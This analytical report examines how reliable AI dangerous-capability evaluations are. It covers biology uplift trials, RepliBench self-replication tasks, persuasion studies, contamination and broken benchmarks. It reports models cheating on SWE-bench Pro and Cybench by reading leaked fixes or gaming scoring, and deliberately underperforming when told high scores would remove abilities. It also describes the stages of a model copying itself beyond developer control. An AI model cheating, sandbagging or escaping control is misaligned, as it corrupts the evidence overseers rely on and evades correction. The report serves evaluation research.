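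The test setup can affect a score nearly as much as the choice of model. On World-Class Bio, a SecureBio test of very specialised knowledge, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53% in April. In June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points better than GPT-5.5, which implies a GPT-5.5 score of about 59%. The two GPT-5.5 scores therefore differ by about six points, or two-thirds of the reported gain between the models.

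Models may refuse to answer questions on dangerous subjects, which makes their scores hard to compare. On another of its tests, about pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, while the GPT-5.5 version refused almost none. If a tester counts refusals as wrong answers, training the next model to refuse less can look like a large jump in knowledge. Leaving out the refused questions avoids that, but then each model is scored on a different set of questions.

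SecureBio now publishes scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, all run with identical configurations. The scores still rise, even with much of the uncertainty about setups removed. The evidence in biology for the first of the four claims is therefore good, but there is much less evidence on how far the knowledge would help a person with bad intentions.

### What the questions leave out

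When the first VCT results came out in 2025, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that AI risked "turning amateurs into capable threat actors". That year, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI questioned whether developers' biology tests measured the risk of biological weapons at all. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the point that such tests don't capture the hands-on skill needed to follow a written procedure. The test questions also use technical language, and a beginner may not know enough to ask them.

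SecureBio had already answered part of this objection by arguing that a beginner can use manuals, tutorials and models to reach the point where an experiment fails. The VCT covers the failures that virologists think people are least likely to solve without experienced help. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about technical language, but it doesn't address beginners who fail because they lack manual skill.

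The question sets also have a more modest defence. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), says that companies used to rely on them to help rule out danger, because a model that knew less than the experts was unlikely to turn a beginner into one. Models now beat the experts on most of these tests, so the tests no longer provide that reassurance.

### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues measured the benefit directly in the laboratory trial mentioned earlier. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic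 sequence. They got objectives and safety training but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

To make the comparison fair, the team chose the main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous biology questions, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

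Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

Too few people succeeded for the trial to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that interval means the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The team had planned the trial assuming that 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result if AI doubled the odds of success.

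The team pooled all five tasks to get a more precise estimate, and found that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it, though the team put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%. This analysis deserves less weight than the main one because the researchers devised it after seeing how few people had finished.

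Some of the details also point towards a small benefit. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. But the more outcomes a team examines, the more likely one is to look impressive by chance, and the cell-culture difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059).

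The trial does count strongly against the most alarming expectations. Before the results were known, many experts had expected about a quarter of the beginners to succeed. Four of 77 succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, using the same Wilson method as for the cyber ranges. A success rate of a quarter is therefore very unlikely for similar beginners using those models in that laboratory.

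### Forecasters who expected more

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report predictions from 77 forecasters. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists' forecasts of 30% and 40% were furthest from the results, and superforecasters' forecasts of 8% and 16% were closest.

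Experts and superforecasters both underestimated the models in the earlier tournament on AI benchmarks, but here most of them overestimated how much the models would help people. Both errors make sense if models are better at answering questions than forecasters expected but less useful to a beginner than their answers suggest.

The forecasters also estimated the risk that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in losses. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they raised it to 0.7%. So they thought the trial measured something relevant to the danger, but only one part of it.

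The result counts against the view that the testing community produces only alarm. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the large AI companies, and the METR author publicised a result that lowered his colleagues' estimates of the risk. But the companies would also welcome evidence that their products are safe, so the funding could be a reason to suspect bias towards either alarm or reassurance. The funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no control over it.

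### Would newer models do better?

The trial used models from mid-2025, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Whether the result still holds for the models of late 2026 depends largely on why the models' help was so ineffective.

If the problem was physical skill, better answers won't help much. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests they needed to see someone do the work. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that most of the difficult steps in making a weapon are physical, and that an unskilled person would have to get through all of them. With seven steps and a 50% chance of success at each, the chance of completing all seven is below 1%.

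That calculation is a good reason not to infer a finished weapon from success at one step. But small improvements multiply if they apply to every step. Raising each chance from 50% to 60% would more than triple the overall chance, from 0.8% to 2.8%. Olvera's argument is strongest if AI helps with only a few steps, as she thinks it does.

If the problem was bad advice, the result may not last, because more accurate models would reduce that problem. Hong and colleagues found that models gave useful instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes when analysing DNA sequences. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and the think-tank RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of their analysis,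 the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle.

The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret pictures of experiments. But those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. AISI reported that in its own unpublished laboratory studies, by contrast, beginners who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Both findings are weak evidence about whether using a model more helps, because people choose how often to ask for help. They might ask more because they are keen, and so also work harder, or because they are struggling.

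A trial without laboratory work found a far larger benefit. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). AISI's protocol-writing trial, described earlier, is similar to this one because its participants also produced a document rather than a virus.

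Models working alone often did better than the beginners they were helping. Hindustan Times reports that beginners with AI scored 28% on the VCT, about half of what the latest models scored by themselves. So beginners were leaving much of the models' ability unused by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. Better interfaces, more practice or models that take the initiative could close some of this gap even if the models knew nothing more.

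The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university-level biology could benefit more from AI than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This matters because an experienced biologist is already much closer to being able to do serious harm. Hong and colleagues saw no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit in cell culture, but they had excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, so their trial doesn't show whether experts would benefit more.

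No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. The METR post proposes running one about every six months. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading set of biology questions, but four people worked on it for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

### The companies' own thresholds

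Developers have to choose precautions before the results of such trials are available. OpenAI said it was treating its August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which triggers extra safeguards. Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known and novel chemical and biological weapons, and it treats its 2026 models as having reached the threshold for known weapons. In its June system card, it said Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons.

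Companies can treat these thresholds as crossed without any demonstration that a beginner could make a weapon. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. That is a sensible reason for precautions, but it is misleading to repeat it as a finding that the models can provide such help.

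Anthropic also tests whether its models help people who already have expertise. In its trial for Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks for their plans with the model and 37% with only the internet. None of the plans was judged fully workable. The benefit is large, but the company designed the trial, chose the marking scheme and had an interest in the result. The trial also assessed only the plans, not whether the biologists could carry them out.

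Anthropic's distinction between known and novel weapons is at least more informative than a single warning would be. A company interested only in making its product sound powerful could have claimed that it had crossed both thresholds. But Anthropic might also have avoided claiming the higher one because crossing it would require more expensive safeguards.

### Self-replication

A model that could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control would be hard to switch off. AISI uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test for the abilities a model would need to do this. The tasks fall into four groups: obtaining a copy of the model's parameters, obtaining computing power, installing the model on it, and keeping the model running. In one task, the model has to pass a financial service's identity checks.

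AISI has tracked 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks across model generations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. This rise is too large to be the result of a few lucky runs, though 11 tasks are a small sample of what a model would have to do to replicate itself.

AISI nonetheless considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. The test tasks are simplified and separate. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four stages, for example, would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

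The actual chance may be much lower, because the models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves and staying installed. A model that always succeeds at the early stages but never at the last one can have a high average and no chance of replicating. The average could also rise for years without changing the overall chance, which could then rise suddenly when models learn the last stage. Scores for each stage are therefore more useful than the headline figure of 60%.

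The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without instructions. At the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model attempting it spontaneously. The published series ends with models from 2025, so it doesn't cover the Astra or Mythos generation. Those models are much better at breaking into networks, which could help with some of the later stages, but their hacking results don't show how they would score on RepliBench.

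### Persuasion

Researchers can test persuasion much more directly, by letting a model talk to people and measuring whether they change their minds or behaviour. Answering a virology question, by contrast, is only indirect evidence of the ability to grow a virus.

In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and Oxford found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are the more important result, because people may politely tell a researcher that they have changed their minds, but they are less likely to give away money just to be polite.

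The human baseline is unusually strong because debaters and canvassers persuade people in competition or for a living, and they did the same task as the models. But comparing AI with people at one date can't show a trend. Experiments that put many models through the same conversations measure change better.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested how persuasive 19 models were with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Training a model to persuade made a bigger difference, raising its effect by up to 51%, and telling it which rhetorical strategy to use raised the effect by up to 27%. The most successful strategy was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

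These results suggest that persuasion is harder than hacking to track by model generation. A political campaign or a fraudster might gain more by tuning an older open-weight model than by waiting for the next frontier release. A graph of only the standard version of each new model would miss that, and could make the danger seem to depend entirely on the largest companies.

The participants had agreed to take part in a study and have a conversation. Outside an experiment, many people would close the chat window, and getting anyone to listen may be the hardest part of a canvasser's job. The experiments therefore measure how well AI persuades people who are already paying attention, not how many people it could reach. However, a computer can hold thousands of conversations at once, while a canvasser can talk to only one person at a time, so a model that was only as good as the professionals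 could still have a much larger total effect.

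## Could the tests themselves produce the rise?

Scores on hacking, biology and self-replication tests have risen, but the underlying ability may have risen by less or more than the scores suggest. A fault in a test distorts the trend only if its effect changes from one model generation to the next. Scoring every model ten points too high doesn't affect the trend, but scoring only the newest models ten points too high adds a false ten-point rise.

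### Answers in the training data

Contamination can easily create a false rise, because newer models learn from later data, and a test's answers tend to spread the longer it is public. Some of the clearest evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects. The model reads a report and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the bug report. Given only a task's identification code, the Gemini model reproduced the fix down to the line numbers.

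OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't clearly call for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Memory may not explain all 31 successes, and earlier models may have solved some of the same problems. Even so, contamination could plausibly account for the entire six-month gain. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

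A company can also fit its models to a test even if no answers leak into the training data. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that once a benchmark is popular, developers keep the techniques that raise scores on it, so models gradually become suited to that benchmark in particular. This also inflates the scores of later models most. New questions of the same kind reveal both problems. When researchers wrote questions resembling GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on them. Keeping questions private prevents most contamination, but a company can still train its models on similar material.

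### Broken tasks

Many of the bug-fixing problems in SWE-bench Verified were unfair. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. Some hidden tests required a function name that the bug report didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't describe.

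The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which a model had often failed. That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the problems OpenAI didn't audit. These faults lower scores and flatten the trend near the top, since a model that solved everything else would stop at about 84%. They inflate the trend only if newer models pass the faulty problems by remembering the answers.

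OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review using AI agents found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, while software engineers put the share at 34.1%. OpenAI estimated it at about 30%. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

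Some of these faults raise scores because the hidden tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include at least ten percentage points from broken tasks.

Broken tasks would have contributed most to the rise if the newest model passed all of them and the oldest passed none. In that case, the oldest model solved 33% of the sound tasks (23.3 ÷ 70) and the newest solved 72% ((80.3 − 30) ÷ 70). Broken tasks alone therefore can't explain the rise, assuming the models solved the sound tasks honestly.

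### Cheating

The public version of SWE-bench Pro contains each project's later history, including the fix the model is supposed to write, and a model can read it with an ordinary command. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing this history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's by about three points.

Later models exploited the leak much more. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to look for cheating in passing runs. They compared models from the same company on tasks they had all passed, and counted a task if the model had cheated in any passing run. The share of tasks with cheating rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This pattern would create a false trend, so raw SWE-bench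 Pro scores from that period are a poor measure of progress. The rating company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Cheating then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra, the next two models. If the earlier scores had depended entirely on cheating, passes should have collapsed too. In OpenAI's comparison, Sol had passed 104 tasks, 71 of them with some cheating, while Astra passed 96 with none that the judges could confirm. The raw score therefore fell slightly from Sol to Astra, even though passes without confirmed cheating rose from 33 to 96.

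That does not measure how much better Astra is, because Sol might have solved many of the 71 tasks honestly if it had tried. The test settings also differed between models, including whether they could reach the leaked history. Cheating can also hide a lack of ability. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13.

Cheating was also much less common on other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well models use a computer's command line, Luo and colleagues confirmed that Sol cheated on about 13% of tasks and recent Claude models on less than 5%.

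Estimates of how often models cheat on hacking tests vary widely. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in 2025 that models had passed by cheating in at least 0.3% of their logs from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. They gave the models web search and, in the basic version, did not tell them to avoid looking up the answers. They also counted more kinds of behaviour as cheating than Hamin and Edelman did.

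They then repeated the runs with a plain instruction not to cheat, and again with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The results for three successive Claude models, out of 23 tasks, were:

| Model | No instruction: passes (honest) | Plain instruction: passes (honest) | Warning: passes (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (15) | 17 (12) | 18 (17) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 (11) | 19 (14) | 18 (17) |
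| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |

Honest passes fell with each new model when there was no instruction, but rose under the plain instruction. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so differences of a few tasks mean little. But Opus 4.8's jump from 8 honest passes without the instruction to 20 with it is much too large to be luck, so the model could evidently do most of the tasks on which it had cheated.

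Throwing out every dishonest pass therefore underestimates what a model can do. Without any instruction, the 22 models had 210 passes in total, of which 132 were honest. With the warning, they had 174 honest passes. Measured against those 174, cheating had inflated the original total by about a fifth, which is a serious error but far less than the 59% found by comparing 210 with 132.

Keeping tasks private prevents a model from looking up published answers, but not from exploiting the scoring. On a partly private test, CAISI found that models had crashed a server by flooding it with data instead of using the intended security flaw. One of them was GPT-4o, so the newest models were not the only ones to do this. On Cybench, by contrast, the only models in CAISI's logs that had succeeded by finding answers online were o3 and GPT-5, two of the more recent ones.

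The surest check is to remove the leaks and then read what the models did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that staff review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation the institute publishes, and that to the institute's knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Asking the models is no substitute, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare behaviour, and recommends using AI tools to search all the transcripts.

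### Bigger budgets, better tools and more attempts

Testers can also raise a new model's score by giving it more computing budget, better software or more tries than its predecessor had. The remedy is to rerun the old model under the new conditions. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Old tools and budget | New tools and budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% |
| New model | 30% | 60% |

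The published scores would show a rise from 20% to 60%. Rerunning the old model with the new tools and budget would give 35%, so on that comparison 25 of the 40 points come from the new model and 15 from the tools and budget.

With the old tools and budget, however, the new model scores only ten points more than the old one (bottom-left cell). Both calculations are correct, because the new model makes better use of the new tools. So 15 of the 40 points come from combining the new model with the new tools and can't be credited to either alone. The comparison between 35% and 60% is usually more relevant for predicting harm, since an attacker can use current tools with any model.

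*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research results from the original code. With the best surrounding software chosen for each task, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each solve every task. The paper concludes that the effects of model and software cannot be cleanly separated. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that on some benchmarks, changing only the software can change which models appear to be best.

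Software can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in which the software made the important decisions and the scoring checked only the form of the answer. Seven models submitted identical answers, and invented records received the same scores as correct ones. A trend measured this way would be flat no matter how much the models improved.

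AISI came closest to separating the model's contribution in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. It ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same software, prompts and budgets. As a sixth benchmark, it added earlier results from its hacking exercises, which had tested ten models with nearly the same procedure. To rule out lucky successes, it counted a task as within a model's ability only if the model succeeded in at least two separate runs. Newer models could do more tasks on all six benchmarks, with some of the largest gains in hacking. Differences in budget or software can't explain those gains, but the study doesn't divide any published rise into shares as in the example above.

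The same experiments show how much unequal token budgets could distort comparisons between models. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a small set of difficult mathematics problems, while nearly doubling an already large budget on SWE-bench Pro added 0.3 points. In the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so comparing an old model on a small budget with a new one on a large budget would badly exaggerate progress. AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks avoids this error because every model had the same limit.

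A low shared limit can still hide some of the newer models' advantage. The best way to avoid both errors is to give all models the same budget and repeat the comparison over a wide range of budgets.

The number of attempts matters for similar reasons. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. AISI found that letting models submit further answers within a run raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark.

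Extra attempts would exaggerate the trend if only the newest model got them, but would often make it look slower if every model did, because newer models generally benefited less from starting over several times. Counting the best of many attempts is reasonable as long as every model gets the same number, since attackers can often retry.

### Tasks chosen because they are easy to score

A test can be free of all these faults and still measure the wrong thing. In the 2025 review that Bean led from Oxford, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% based at least part of their scoring on exact matches with a set answer. Most defined the ability they claimed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were disputed. Only 53.4% of the papers gave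 any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to measure (construct validity), and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

The review left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, and the period it covered ended before most of the tests in this dispute existed. So although it is a good reason to ask whether a dangerous-capability evaluation is valid, it doesn't show that AISI's evaluations are invalid.

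This kind of selection probably makes progress look broader than it is. A company can train a model by trial and error on any task that a program can score, so models are likely to improve fastest on such tasks. METR's finding that models do worse on messier work fits this explanation. To check it, evaluators could include tasks that people have to judge as a whole and see whether scores on those rise as quickly.

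The objection is weaker for hacking than for biology, because recovering an administrator's password hash is easy to check and is something real attackers want to do.

### Faults that hide ability

Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an account of AISI's methods, notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show how many more tasks a model could solve if engineers adapted its software to the job. Weak elicitation understates a trend if testers have years to learn how to use old models and only days with a new one. It overstates the trend if testers have become more skilled over time and never retest the old models. Rerunning old models with the latest methods would reveal either error.

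Counting refusals as failures can distort a trend in either direction. Refusal rates in SecureBio's tests varied enough between models to create an entirely false rise. Testers can avoid this by disabling the safeguards, as AISI does, or by reporting refusals separately.

A model might also fail on purpose. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI, published an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead the developers to remove some of its abilities. The experiment shows that a model can underperform deliberately, but not that models commonly do so in dangerous-capability evaluations.

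A model that underperformed only on tests would have to recognise them. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell test transcripts from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If newer models are better at recognising tests and also underperform on them, the true trend is steeper than the measured one. Underperformance could create a false rise only if older models had underperformed more than newer ones, which seems unlikely given how much less capable they were.

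Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect than cheating. Testers can read a model's reasoning for signs of it, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there, and they might also underperform without mentioning it. Another check is to train the model briefly on correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues did this in 2024 with models they had trained to hide an ability, and a few good examples were often enough to recover it. Outside testers usually can't run this check because they don't have access to the model's training.

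### What artefacts alone would have to explain

These faults have seriously damaged some well-known benchmarks, probably SWE-bench Pro most of all. But the argument that ability has risen doesn't depend on SWE-bench Pro. AISI reported rapid improvement in every area it tested, using tests with little in common, and each of the usual explanations fits only some of the results.

Contamination could raise scores on published virology questions, but it poorly explains the rise on AISI's private biology and chemistry questions. Bigger budgets can't explain the trend on cyber tasks, because every model had the same limit. Leaked answers can't explain the results on Zero Energy, which had no planned route, and lenient scoring can't either, because its goal could be checked exactly. Zero Energy's misconfigured router can't explain GPT-6 Astra's lead over Sol on Irregular's tests. Broken tasks mostly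 lower scores.

If the whole rise were an artefact, each test would therefore have to have its own fault, and all the faults would have to grow over the same years and favour newer models. That could happen by coincidence in one or two tests, but it is not believable across a whole series of them.

Companies train their models heavily on tidy tasks with checkable answers, which could affect all of these tests. Such training would produce real skill, including at breaking into simulated networks, but some of it might not carry over to messier conditions. This is the most plausible way the tests could still mislead. It would make the rise narrower than the scores suggest, and testers can't find out how much narrower by adding more tasks of the same kind.

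## Who runs the tests, and how far can they be trusted?

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the tester has a reason to want a particular result, or if the developer decides which results to publish. The testers in this dispute differ in who funds them, how they get access to the models, and what they stand to gain.

| Tester | Who pays | Access to closed models | Who can hold results back | Gain from an alarming result | Gain from a reassuring result |
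|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Investors and customers | Complete | The developer | Publicity, a name for candour | Cheaper safeguards, earlier release |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreements | The institute, within its agreements | Budget and influence | Investment by AI companies |
| Non-profits | Donors | Voluntary, often free | The non-profit, and the developer through redactions | Donations and influence | Good relations with developers |
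| Paid contractors | Usually the developer | By contract | Depends on the contract | More testing work | Repeat business |
| Academics | Universities, grants, sometimes companies | Usually the public version | The academics | Attention and citations | Industry funding and jobs |
| Outsiders testing open-weight models | Anyone | None needed | The outsider | Varies | Varies |

Almost every tester could benefit from either result, so we can't infer from their motives which way the published results might be biased. The terms of access and the testers' past conduct are more informative.

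### Nearly dangerous is a comfortable place to be

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that developers use alarming results to their own advantage and damage the evaluators' credibility in the process. A finding that a model can hack or scheme also suggests that the model is powerful. The developer chooses which outsiders get early access and which results to feature in its system card, the report it publishes with a new model. It can therefore highlight results that are scary enough to impress people but not to stop the release.

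News coverage adds to the pressure. Leicht points out that a model misbehaving in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as one misbehaving in 50%. Evaluators who need attention therefore have a reason to favour tests that produce such headlines, and the public may come to see their work as part of the developer's publicity. Leicht doesn't accuse evaluators of faking anything, and blames much of the problem on the press and the companies.

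He also worries that if no disaster follows an alarming result, opponents of regulation could accuse the evaluators of raising false alarms. He wrote around the time of OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, when companies routinely released models alongside alarming results that had no effect on the release. He proposes that evaluations end in a clear recommendation, anywhere from "don't release" to "release without limits", so that people can later check who was right.

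The selection Leicht describes can make a single result badly misleading. It affects a series of results much less when the tester runs every model on the same tasks and publishes the low scores too, as AISI does with its hacking exercises.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the companies' safety practices, complained in 2025 of the opposite error, that developers' reports mostly failed to support their claims that models were safe. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on most of the company's biological-threat tests, but OpenAI placed the model below its high-risk threshold without explaining what score would have changed that decision.

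He also thought the companies were drawing out too little of their models' ability. On one group of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although METR had already got 0.51 from the model's predecessor. Google DeepMind's score on another research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

METR (2026) later made a similar complaint about Anthropic's February risk report, saying it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

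Leicht and Stein-Perlman can both be right about the same company. The most convenient result for a company is a model just below its own danger threshold, which sounds formidable but doesn't yet require the strictest safeguards. OpenAI's statement in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats fits this pattern well. But both OpenAI and Anthropic have since treated models as having reached biological thresholds without waiting for proof.

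### "Not yet twice as fast"

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This seems to count against hype, since a company that only wanted to impress investors would presumably have claimed the doubling.

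But Anthropic also had a reason to want an estimate below two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI use is a plausible cause. Any incentive to avoid meeting the threshold would therefore have worked against an incentive to exaggerate progress.

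METR's later work suggests that if the August report erred, it erred on the low side. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A separate METR assessment published the same day attributed most of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI. Anthropic's share prospectus said the company "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

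The August statement could still have been correct when Anthropic made it. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Another card gave about 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding unreleased models. The speed-up may have passed two times, or come close, during the autumn.

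The August figure is therefore weak evidence against bias, because a company protecting itself from its own rules would also have welcomed it. Other disclosures in the same risk report are harder to explain as self-interest. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in its automatic filters against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months, an admission that would not help it sell software. The company also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

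METR also based its headline on benchmarks, which showed progress only about twice as fast, although it published much more dramatic estimates. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR was evidently not just confirming what it already believed. Mowshowitz says that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, now one of its researchers, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

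### METR's money and its manners

METR gets most of its money from donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*.

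METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

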